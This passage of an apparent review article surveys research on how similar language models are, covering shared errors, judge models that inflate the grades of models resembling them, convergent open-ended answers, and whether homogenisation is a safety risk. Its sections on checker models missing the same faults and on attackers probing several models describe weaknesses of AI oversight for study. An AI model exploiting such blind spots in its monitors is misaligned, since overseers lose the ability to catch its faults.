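| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The random baseline is too low, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all mistakes and the others 15% each, two models that err independently will agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. The gap between 60% and 33% therefore doesn't prove that the models learned the same mistakes from the same source. But a mistake that both the worker and the checker make does the same damage whatever its origin.

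More accurate models shared more of their errors. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions that both got wrong. For two models one standard deviation more accurate, Kim and colleagues' regression gives about 74%. Sharing a developer added 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, where sharing a base architecture added another 8.

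Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when each samples from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 0.65. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.42.

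They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. Errors in the answer key could explain some of it, because two models that both give the true answer when the key is wrong are counted as making the same mistake. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they can't show whether the trend has continued in current models.

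### Judges and teachers

Developers often use one model to grade another, and errors the two share inflate the grades. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and the model it grades is right on 60%. Both are right on 55% and both are wrong on 15%. Suppose also that the judge accepts every answer that matches its own. If the two give the same wrong answer to a third of the questions they both miss, the model's grade is 55 + 5 = 60%, which equals its true accuracy. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions, the grade rises to 64%.

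Kim and colleagues found this inflation when they used leading models as judges, with each judge's answers replacing the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to up to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen 41%. Across models, the judges' scores correlated with the models' similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

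A judge model that has learned a false claim will accept it from any model that makes it, even if the judge doesn't favor a familiar style. Choosing a judge from another company therefore reduces the problem only if that judge makes different mistakes.

Differences between models also help when one trains another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models gained more when the two were less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Controlling for the difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35. The smaller model's labels can convey knowledge that the larger one lacks, but they convey less when the two models' knowledge overlaps more.

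### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether models also converge when many answers are acceptable. Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse stories, from four developers' models, suggest they do. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this on a larger scale. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and gave 100 of them to 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times.

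In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases to describe a phone case. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

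Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear because developers keep their training details private. They suggest that shared data sources or training on other models' output may be responsible, but they did not test either explanation.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how much these results show. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a baseline of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Pairs of these answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests.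 The difference still indicates some convergence, but the original comparison exaggerated it.

They also labelled each answer by what it compared time to. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, the figures were 80.5% and 13.6%. The models had one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, which is arguably more concentrated than two clusters would be. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried.

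A simple change to the prompt can help a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas did not clearly increase.

Neither study compares the models with people, who have also described time as a river for thousands of years. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare them, on creative tasks, and found that language models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were.

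### Similar meaning, different form

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, published in November, argue that a single embedding score hides important differences. They compared 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended requests, using 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, layout and style. For each measure they computed

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

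D_intra is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same request. D_inter is the same average for answers from different models, and D_random is the average distance between answers paired at random from the whole collection. N is 1 if answers from different models differ no more, on average, than two answers from the same model.

| Measure | N |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.91 |
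| Sentence-by-sentence match in information | 0.81 |
| Use of lists | 0.70 |
| Length | 0.43 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.34 |
| Opening phrases | 0.12 |

The models mostly said similar things in different words. The figure of 0.91 depends on a reference much like the one that Schaeffer and colleagues criticize, because most random pairs answer different requests. Its D_random is 0.895. If the reference distance were 0.3, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues' different ideas would suggest, N would be 0.62. (They used another embedding model, so this is only a rough guide.)

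Qiu and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. The ratings for meaning had a correlation of 0.42 with embedding similarity and 0.61 with the sentence-by-sentence measure. Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with the ratings for form.

They then compared 15 open models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. Newer models repeated themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but differences between models grew on 14 of 21 measures. Embeddings of different models' answers moved 10% closer together, while the sentence-by-sentence distance between answers grew by 9.6%. The models' sizes and designs also changed from year to year, so these changes have no single clear cause.

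Differences in form do little to improve oversight, because two checkers that give the same wrong verdict in different words still miss the same fault. The growing distance in sentence-level information is more encouraging, but it was measured on open-ended requests and doesn't show that the models' errors became less correlated.

### How much comes from post-training

None of these studies measures how much of the similarity comes from post-training, shared data or rising accuracy. Kim and colleagues' regressions explain 34% to 61% of the variation between pairs of models, using factors such as developer and accuracy, but they include no measure of training data or post-training. The regressions also can't explain similarity that comes from something all the models share, such as the same web pages, because that doesn't vary between pairs.

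Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and shared errors was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training contributes. The most direct evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. The embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, but the answers increasingly differed in their headings and in their opening and closing phrases.

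These figures leave out the effect of SFT, because the base models needed example answers in their prompts and so weren't directly comparable. They also cover only two models, both from the Allen Institute for AI, and their post-training may be more alike than that of models from two competing companies.

The shares due to pretraining data and post-training may not even be separable. In the earlier example of metaphors about time, fine-tuning raised the proportion that used a river from 24% to 80%, even though there were no rivers in the fine-tuning data. Two such models would both choose a river 6% of the time before fine-tuning and 64% afterwards. The preference comes from pretraining data, but it rarely produces matching answers until post-training strengthens it in both models.

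### Variety in factual claims

Similar systems could also narrow what people learn about the world. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each. A program split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. They measured diversity by the effective number of claims, adjusted so that each model's sample covered the same share of what it might say.

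Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 2,621 effective claims per topic. The top 40 pages of a Google search had 3,110, or 19% more. Giving the models search results raised their average of 940 claims by about 660. Large models made fewer distinct claims than small ones.

The improvement may be compatible with Qiu and colleagues' finding that newer models repeat themselves more. Qiu and colleagues compared answers to the same request, whereas Wright and colleagues pooled answers to 200 requests. If a model gives nearly the same answer each time to a particular request but responds more to differences between requests, it would look narrower in Qiu and colleagues' study and more varied in Wright and colleagues'. The two studies also tested different models on different tasks.

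Wright and colleagues' count also doesn't measure similarity between models, because two models with 2,000 effective claims each might make the same claims or have none in common. False claims raise the count too, and Wright and colleagues say that diversity should be considered together with factuality.

Their results on language are more relevant to shared gaps. For topics from five of eight countries, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language version, and the reverse was never true. Someone who asks a second model for another view may therefore get the same English-language account.

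### People's own writing and ideas

Similar answers matter more if people adopt them. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people wrote short stories with or without ideas from a language model. The ideas made the stories individually more creative but more similar to each other.

These two results are compatible. If 100 writers each replace their own weak idea with the same good suggestion, every story may improve while the number of different ideas falls from 100 to one. Each writer still has a reason to accept the suggestion.

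In an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), however, people who saw many AI-generated ideas produced a more diverse collection of ideas, though the individual ideas were no more creative. AI suggestions can widen or narrow a group's ideas, perhaps depending on how varied the suggestions are and how people use them. Both experiments used short creative tasks, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure.

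### Is homogenisation a safety problem?

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that homogenization should be a central concern of AI safety. Rare cases often carry the most information or the highest stakes, and models that favour common patterns tend to erase minorities who are already underrepresented in the data. Over time, a narrower range of stories and ideas could make it harder for people to imagine alternatives, which Rios-Sialer counts among the existential risks of AI.

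The paper illustrates the immediate harm with an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for a love story about a nurse, it usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, it wrote about same-sex relationships more often. The experiment shows a stereotype in one model. The claim that such stereotypes could lead to a lasting loss of human influence is much more speculative, and the experiments on people's writing fall far short of establishing it.

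People often want AI systems to agree. Every system should give the same boiling point for water, and every system should refuse to help someone build a weapon. Rios-Sialer accepts that developers deliberately make models more uniform for safety, but objects that this can have unintended side effects and doesn't guarantee safety. The paper's framework lets the people affected choose which differences matter, so it doesn't require variety in refusals or facts.

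Similarity between systems can even help when an attacker needs only one of them to fail. Suppose that ten models each comply with 1% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, an attacker who sends a request to all ten has a 9.6% chance that at least one complies. If the models are identical, the chance is 1%, but an attack that succeeds on one also works on all the others. Similarity hurts when several checkers examine the same output, because one correct verdict is enough to catch a fault, and at least one checker is more likely to be correct if their errors are independent.

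Kim and colleagues' simulated job market shows similar trade-offs. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent random rankings, the figure would be 0.3%, and with one shared model it would be 75%. (Some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job.)

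In a version where each firm could hire only one person, however, applicants who found a job ended up at firms they liked better when all the firms used the same model. The latest models made more similar decisions than a random selection of models, but the best applicants were most likely to be hired when firms used the latest ones, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.
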